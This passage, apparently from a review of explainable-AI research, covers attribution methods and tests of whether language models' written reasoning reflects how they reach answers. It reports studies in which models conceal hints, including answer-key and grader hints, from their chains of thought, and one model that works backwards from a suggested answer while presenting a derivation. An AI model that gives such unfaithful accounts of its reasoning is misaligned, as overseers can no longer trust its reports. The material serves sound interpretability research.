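Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds, averages their attributions, and reports a tie where the models disagree. In simulated data with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, a single model's ranking of correlated features flipped 16 to 19 percent of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3 and 4 percent but takes 25 times as much training. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was still 30 percent with 25 models and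 reached zero only with 50.

Averaging also makes the explanation describe a group of models instead of a single one. A hospital uses one model, and SHAP applied to that model with the same settings gives the same ranking every time. If the model relies more on perimeter than on area, a tie misdescribes it, even though a retrained model might rely more on area. An engineer looking for a fault in the deployed model needs that model's own attributions. The average is better for learning what models trained on such data tend to rely on.

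### An accurate model and the world it predicts

Neither the single ranking nor the average shows whether perimeter or area matters more in the growth of a tumour, yet people read attributions as if they did. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 percent drew conclusions about the data, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied, when the method had explained only a model.

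Ragodos and colleagues then tested such conclusions on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. Although the true relationships were linear, the features were independent, and the models predicted well, the explanations often failed to match the true effects and sometimes had the wrong sign. Part of the reason is that a SHAP value depends on both a feature's effect and how far the feature lies from its average. Suppose the risk truly rises by 0.01 with every heartbeat per minute, a model has learned this exactly, and the average heart rate is 80. For a patient with a heart rate of 60, the SHAP value for heart rate is −0.2. This correctly describes the model, because the patient's heart rate puts the risk below average, but a reader could wrongly take the minus sign to mean that a faster heart rate lowers the risk.

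Ragodos and colleagues could reduce such errors, for instance by dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. But Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of an accurate model need not reveal what causes the disease or even what its signs are. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison is a test of how the disease itself works.

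Hospital staff may position very ill patients differently from healthier ones when taking chest X-rays. If they do so in every hospital that supplies images, a model that detects posture makes the same predictions on those images as a model that detects diseased lungs. Testing on images from more hospitals does not help if posture and illness go together there too. A faithful explanation would show that the model relies on posture, but it would show reliance on a cloudy patch of lung in the same way. A radiologist can tell the two apart only by already knowing that posture is not a symptom.

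Researchers could tell whether the model relies on signs of disease or on posture by testing it on a seriously ill patient who lies in the position typical of a healthy one. If no such patient is available, they can add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that images everyone in the same position. Both approaches require knowledge from outside the model.

Oh and Jin consider a model that is right about every possible patient and uses no misleading feature. Its internal steps could still differ from the process in the body, because many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Oh and Jin agree that doctors can make predictions without knowing the mechanism, and that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis for others to test. They object to treating the explanation as a finding about the disease before anyone has tested it.

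The feature a driving model responds to can also differ from the actual hazard on the road. A model might slow down wherever lane markings are worn because, in its training footage, worn markings mostly appeared next to roadworks. A faithful explanation would highlight the markings. An engineer who treated worn markings as equivalent to roadworks would expect the car to be safe around roadworks, but it would not slow down for a crew working on a freshly painted street.

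## Laboratory tests where the right explanation is known

Checking an explanation requires knowing what the model computed, and with a black box nobody knows this. An explanation that looks wrong may be a bad one, or it may accurately describe a model that works in an unexpected way. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tumour detector trained on X-rays in which every positive image has a small cross at the bottom. The model learns to detect the cross, so a faithful heatmap highlights it, and a user who expects to see a tumour will call the heatmap bad.

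Researchers test attribution methods on cases constructed so that they know the correct explanation, or at least know that it must change. The impossibility theorems show that these methods can fail, and the tests measure how badly they fail on particular models. The results hold for the constructed cases, and extending them to a hospital's model requires a separate argument.

### Randomising the network's weights

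A network's weights hold everything it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers makes the network's outputs useless, and an explanation of those outputs should change as well. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change in this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, in 17 stages from the output layer back to the input. At each stage they compared the new saliency maps with the original ones.

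Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It did not change the maps from Guided Backpropagation, even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, the method that brought out the stripes of the "tiger cat", multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, and it also failed the test.

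Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training examples but did no better than chance on new images. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

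Some saliency maps can look convincing because they trace outlines. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces very similar pictures without using any model. An observer who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognised the bird.

With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which reproduces part of the image in the map. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and when the comparison included them, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer who sees only the magnitude of each attribution would miss this change.

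Later work found that passing the test means less than failing it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a method can get an excellent score by producing noise. The test often measures change with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. One factor in it is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

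where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. Two patches of unrelated random dots have a covariance of zero. The factor is then close to zero, which the test counts as a large change and therefore as a success. Gradients in this type of network resemble noise, which helps to explain their good scores.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so the lake should be blank on the map both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the outputs strongly correlated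 with the original ones.

When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Both results can be true, because a map of outlines may mark the object that affects a trained network's output and still mark it just as clearly when the network's weights are random.

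The result of the test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because its map picked out the relevant object for the trained network but not for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomised weights. The test can therefore rule out a method for a given network and task, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

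### Planting a shortcut

Engineers often use explanations to look for shortcuts. To test this, a researcher can plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

In the hand X-rays, which the model sorts by bone age, the researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the images of children before puberty. In other versions the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that the model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays it had placed in other age groups and counted how often its answer switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if its answer switched more than 85 percent of the time,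 and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every shortcut tested.

They compared the resulting saliency maps using SSIM. Two unrelated images score close to 0, and a score above 0.75 means high similarity. The middle column of the table gives the range of scores for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image.

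| Maps compared, for bone age and the hospital tag | Three gradient methods | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged X-ray, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged X-ray, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, both on an untagged X-ray | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

If a tester already suspects the tag and picks a tagged image, the methods succeed in highlighting it. But the maps also highlight the tag, somewhat less strongly, when the model ignores it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it.

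The last row represents a tester who doesn't know about the tag and looks at ordinary, untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. The Guided Backpropagation results clearly support this, since the faulty model's maps look much like the normal model's. For the other three methods, the similarity is weak even on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But an engineer could hardly use that difference without a normal model for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a tester who was looking for it.

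The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that there might be a shortcut. Without explanations, both groups gave a classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, uninformed participants gave it a 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. Part of that caution may have been general doubt, because one kind of explanation, a ranking of influential training images, also lowered the rating of a classifier that did not rely on a shortcut from 4 to 3.

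Among the informed participants, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance, so it can test for a tag only if the user thinks to look for one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may still be effective.

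A more recent experiment, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), varied how common the shortcut was. The paper's method traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. The researchers trained networks on pictures of dogs, ships and automobiles, adding a small patch to a varying share of the dog pictures, and then put the same patch on test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs, and more of the most salient pixels fell inside the patch. The explanations therefore reflected how strongly the networks relied on the patch, as well as whether they relied on it. However, the researchers chose test images that contained the patch, so here too the method succeeded with a shortcut they already knew about.

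### Explaining models with a known formula

A planted tag shows where an explanation should point, but not what numbers it should give. To check the numbers, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, used models whose output is a sum of separate terms:

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\bigl(x_{D_j}\bigr).$$

Each term $f_j$ uses only the features in a set $D_j$, and its value is that set's true contribution to the output. If a term combines two features, the test compares its value with the sum of the contributions that the explanation assigns to those features.

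SHAP should do well on models that are sums of single-feature terms. Revealing feature $i$ changes the output of such a model by $f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$, whichever features have already been revealed, so SHAP's average over all orders equals the feature's true contribution. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested models trained on real data. They measured the cosine distance between true and explained contributions, which is 0 if the two are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated. SHAP's distance was at most 0.003 for data on house prices, recidivism and credit, and 0.049 for small images of digits. LIME's distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

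One network predicted Boston house prices partly from the proportion of Black residents in a town. SHAP recovered that relationship with a small error. LIME captured only the feature's average contribution. A method called MAPLE missed the effect, so an auditor who relied on it could have cleared a model that used race.

A version of SHAP called SHAPR fills gaps with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. It did worse than ordinary SHAP, with distances between 0.11 and 0.21 on the data it could handle. This fits the earlier example, where filling gaps this way gives cough half the credit even though the model uses only fever.

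Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas. The errors of all five methods they tested grew as the formulas used more features, contained more interactions, and combined more features in each interaction. Not every method could explain every formula, partly because altering an input can make it invalid, for example by putting a negative number inside a logarithm. SHAP could explain 91 percent of the formulas and LIME 39 percent, so LIME's average error covers mostly the simpler formulas.

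The scoring can give zero error to an explanation that splits an interaction into separate shares for each feature. Model A from the fever-and-cough example has one term, 0.8 × fever × cough. SHAP gives each symptom 0.4, which adds up to 0.8, so the error is zero, even though Model B gets the same explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add a score for how well the features in an explanation overlap with those in each term. For Model A this score is one half, because each share covers one of the two symptoms in the term.

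Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their test can show that an explanation method is poor but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models. They also argue that ordinary neural networks contain more and larger interactions than the test models, so a method that fails on the test models is unlikely to do better on a black box.

### High-fidelity explanations that misled law students

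Carmichael and Scheirer also found that methods whose explanations accurately predicted the model's output did not always identify the right contributions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied how this gap between fidelity and faithfulness affects people who read explanations. Using data on about 32,000 defendants, they built a model for bail decisions from readable rules. They therefore knew exactly how it worked, but most participants did not see the rules. The model used race and gender. For instance, one rule classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky.

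Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then fitted three surrogate models, each with different features, to the same bail model. They showed 41 of the students either one surrogate or the bail model itself, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

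| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the desired features only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, so one student changes a percentage by roughly ten points, but the gap between 10 and 70 percent is much larger. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. Fidelity was almost the same for all three surrogates, so it cannot account for the difference. In their written reasons, the students mostly discussed whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

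Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match a model's every output and still misidentify the features the model uses. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data, and the model returns 1 whenever the prohibited one is at least zero. A surrogate that applies the same rule to the permitted feature agrees with the model in every case. Only changing one feature without the other can distinguish the surrogate from the model. In a small follow-up, six participants could request explanations for particular groups, such as defendants of one race, and only one of the six trusted the model. Carmichael and Scheirer note that developers can also design a biased classifier so that LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations of it.

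### Deleting features and measuring the change

Researchers who study a real network have no formula to compare with, but they can still change its input. If an explanation marks certain words, pixels or findings as important, deleting them should change the output. Three common measures apply this idea in different ways. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the label being explained and let $R$ be the set of features that the explanation marks as important. Then

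$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Sufficiency (SUFF) is the drop in the score when only the marked features remain. A small drop is good because it means they support the output by themselves. Comprehensiveness (COMP) is the drop when only the marked features are deleted. Here a large drop is good because it means the output depended on them.

Infidelity uses the numbers in an attribution $\phi$ and not just a selection of features:

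$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

$I$ is a random change subtracted from the input. The product $\phi^{\top}I$ is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, which could be four findings in a patient's record. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Deleting one finding lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the finding. The table compares three attributions, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness computed from the two highest-rated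 findings in each.

| Attribution to findings 1, 2, 3, 4 | Top two findings | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that selects findings 2 and 3 does better on sufficiency than the one that selects 3 and 4, but worse on comprehensiveness. The attribution that gives the exact effect of deleting each finding on its own has an infidelity of zero, yet it ranks last on the other two measures because the findings interact. Deleting finding 1 lowers the score by 12 points when the other three are present, but findings 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1.

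Adding a finding never lowers this model's score, so the conflict between the measures is not due to erratic behavior. Because the model is invented, the example proves that the measures can conflict but doesn't show how often they do. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle which changes to the input should count, and that evaluators have to justify their choice by what the explanation is for. A doctor needs sufficiency to check whether the marked findings alone would trigger an alarm, and comprehensiveness to check whether the alarm would stop without them if they might be recording errors.

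Deletion, like LIME's grey patches, can mislead because it produces inputs unlike the training data. The FunnyBirds benchmark avoids this problem with computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings still resembles the training data. A part's true importance is the change in the network's output when that part is removed.

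Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this design to silhouettes, time series and tables. They tested nine methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and found significant limitations. However, which explanations count as correct depends on how importance is defined. Suppose a third fever-and-cough model returns 0.9 if the patient has fever, cough or both, and 0.1 otherwise. If importance means the effect of removing one symptom, neither symptom has any importance for a patient with both. SHAP gives each symptom 0.4 and would be marked wrong, although the model uses only these two symptoms. In the tests on tables, the true importance is the effect of lowering a feature by one of 100 steps, while SHAP compares the feature with zero. Some of the measured error may therefore come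 from comparing the effects of different changes.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the measures themselves on images where the right explanation was known. They placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds had no connection with the label, and the networks classified about 99 percent of new images correctly. The networks therefore did not rely on the background, so a correct map should mark only the shape. A network might still use only part of the shape, such as the corners of a square.

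Average Drop, a widely used measure, did worst. It multiplies the image by the saliency map, so only the highlighted parts remain visible, and records how far the network's confidence falls. A map that highlights everything leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. In a separate test on 1,000 ordinary photographs, a map with the same value at all but two pixels scored about as well as real saliency maps.

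ROAD, another measure, gave such empty maps low scores. It removes the pixels ranked most important in one run and those ranked least important in another, fills the gaps with a blend of the surrounding pixels, and compares the network's confidence in the two runs. Because it uses only the ranking, it cannot detect a map that ranks the pixels correctly but exaggerates their values. Domeniconi and colleagues combined ROAD with two other measures to correct for this. The combination matched the known answers best on the shapes and did about as well as ROAD alone on FunnyBirds.

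### Comparing explanation methods with one another

Attribution methods can explain the same prediction differently, so it matters which one a hospital chooses. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and named their finding the "disagreement problem". Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. A doctor could therefore see a different main reason for the same diagnosis after a change of software.

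Two explanations of the same model can differ and both be correct. Integrated Gradients, for example, gave two different, correct explanations of Model A when the baseline changed. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data with known answers, found that no single method was best under all conditions. It recommends that software let users choose the attribution method and see how accurate that method was in tests.

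Explanation methods can agree because they all miss the same thing, so their agreement does not confirm that they are right. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all gave 0.4 to each symptom for both Model A and Model B. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports a similar result inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small classifier used these features to predict whether a film review was positive, and three attribution methods estimated how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

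The feature rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how far its output shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The size of these effects correlated with the attributions at only 0.20 to 0.28, and the attributions did not reliably predict the direction. Inaccurate attributions may not account for the whole gap, because the attributions explained the small classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, and the two models may use the features differently.

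Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions distinguished the features that had changed from the others with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.52. They suggest that the methods detect a feature's influence more reliably when the feature is present than when it is absent.

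## Tests of the reasons language models give for their answers

Separate procedures produced the attributions in the GPT-2 experiment, but a language model can also write its own reasons for an answer, which read like an account of how it reached that answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to work as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74 percent of the time. Its explanations cited the applicants' ages, skills and traits but never their gender. The researchers then swapped only the genders. If the explanations had been accurate, the model would still have usually chosen the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time.

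### Causes and reports

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer is therefore part of the input for the answer and can help cause it. Even then, the reasoning may not correctly describe what produced the answer.

Suppose a model writes that a 70-kilogram patient needs 2 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, multiplies to get 140, and copies 140 into its answer. The written calculation is a cause of the answer and also reports how the model reached it. Now suppose a remark in the prompt leads the model to argue for a particular drug, and the argument leads it to recommend that drug. The argument helped to cause the recommendation but does not report the remark's influence. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, though it may still report the causes correctly.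 It may also fail to report them, if the model only writes the sort of justification that usually goes with such an answer.

Even text that comes before the answer can fail to affect it, because the network still has the question in its input and can compute the answer directly from that. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the square root of 144. A network might recall that 12 × 12 is 144, apply a method for finding roots, and match the problem to similar ones in its training data, all at once. Deleting one written step would then not change the answer, because the network also computes it in other ways. Extra text can also help regardless of its content, because producing it gives the network more computation before it answers. The paper cites experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such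 as dots.

Training does not rule out a mismatch between the reasoning a language model writes and how it reaches its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a chain of thought is evaluated by its answer, which a model can get right without following the steps it wrote down.

### Adding a hint to the question

If researchers add something to a question that changes a model's answer, they know one cause of the new answer and can check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then often chose A for a new question and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. This particular trick no longer works on some newer models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tried it on ChatGPT-5,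 Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using medical exam questions and B as the repeated option. The models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2 percent of the time.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, acknowledge hints that change their answers. Chen and colleagues used six types of hint. They asked each question with and without the hint, kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent.

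*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the first position.

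| Hint | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token did not predict its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its score in 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates therefore depend on both the test and the model.

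The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on the method of judging. Young also used a procedure that accepted any chain of thought containing certain phrases and sent the rest to three judge models. This procedure put the acknowledgment rate for the professor hint at 97.3 percent, compared with 53.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then presents the answer as the model's own conclusion passes the phrase search, but a judge that checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint can reject it.

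Users who read only the final answer learn still less. By a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4 percent of them, and only in its answer in 0.5 percent.

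Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. Any short text must leave out most of what a large network computes. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed. They then sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 0.9 with 16 chains for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When tags or black squares marked the answer, sampling more chains made little difference.

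The rise for Gemma shows that the model can mention the professor, not that it usually does. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of about 13 percent would be enough to give a 0.9 probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts. A single explanation would then omit the hint 87 percent of the time. The judge model used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent.

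### Editing the reasoning

Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning mentions something that influenced its answer. To learn whether the reasoning itself affects the answer, researchers edit it and see whether the answer changes. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues truncated and paraphrased Claude models' chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them. The answers often stayed the same, but Young reports that the effect varied greatly between tasks. Researchers have since made similar edits to the reasoning of driving models.

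Sometimes researchers don't need to edit a model's written reasoning to show that it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without noting the correction. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's, so the model must have done some of the computation outside the text.

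In a simple successor to Lanham's tests, Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that did not mention a hint, replaced each chain with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in as many as 72 percent in one test of a larger model. In a second test, they adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then asked for the answer without a chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This test is lenient because a chain passes if it contains even one such step.

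They also separated the hint's direct effect from the effect that passes through the reasoning. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads question $x$ and reasoning $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes after reading the hint. Then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

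Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning it prompted raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. In this case, the hint acts mostly through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

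Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for all three small models on every task when the hint was a professor's opinion. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was the answer in tags. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the tags was negative, so the reasoning worked against the hinted answer. These results refute the idea that models always add their chains of thought after deciding. But a chain of thought that carries a hint's influence without mentioning the hint helps cause the answer without fully explaining it, because a reader cannot learn from it that the professor's opinion mattered.

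Editing a chain of thought also has the same weakness as covering part of an image with a grey patch. A chain of thought with a missing step may be unlike anything the model would write, and Barez and colleagues note that the answer may change for that reason alone. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the results of such checks depend on the type of explanation, the model and the task, so a test on arithmetic is weak evidence about diagnosis.

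### Comparing the reasons with internal measurements

None of these tests shows which calculation the network performed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. As Barez and colleagues describe the study, the model added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", and partly with features that calculate sums. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have caused the answer, and it left out the lookup features.

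Another test examined reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced the intermediate value 0.8 because that would lead to 4. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news article about the research, adds that without a suggested answer, the model described using a calculator in its chain of thought, but the tracing showed that it had guessed. On an easier problem, the written and traced steps matched.

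Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the tracing works. The models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position. The researchers train a replacement for the perceptrons that uses features a person can more easily label:

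$$a^{\ell}=h\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\bigr),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}a^{k}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the input to layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ is a long list of features, most of which the function $h$ switches off. The features from this layer and all earlier ones combine to give $\hat y^{\ell}$, an approximation of the original perceptron's output. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and the use of many features at once.

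To study one prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights fixed. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is then a simple product, so they can graph the effects that lead from the prompt's words to the answer. They remove connections that barely affect the answer and label the remaining features.

Every step of this procedure loses some information about the original model. The replacement model is a surrogate in the sense used earlier, although the researchers fit it to the network's intermediate values as well as its final outputs. According to the notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement predicts the same next token as the original model on only half of the prompts. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. Because the researchers fix the attention weights, the graph shows where attention moved information but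 not why. Finally, the labels are human interpretations.

Researchers can check a graph by changing a feature's value and observing the model's output. If the output changes as the graph implies, the feature has a causal role. The software package *circuit-tracer* lets anyone run this test on models that have such replacements. It is harder to show that a model does not do something. The addition graph can give good evidence that lookup features contribute to the answer, but it cannot rule out a carrying step in the part of the computation that the features miss. Anthropic itself says the method shows only part of what happens inside the model.

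### Predicting answers to related questions

The most favourable evidence for models' written reasons comes from a test that does not examine the internal calculation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions about topics such as heart disease, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features.

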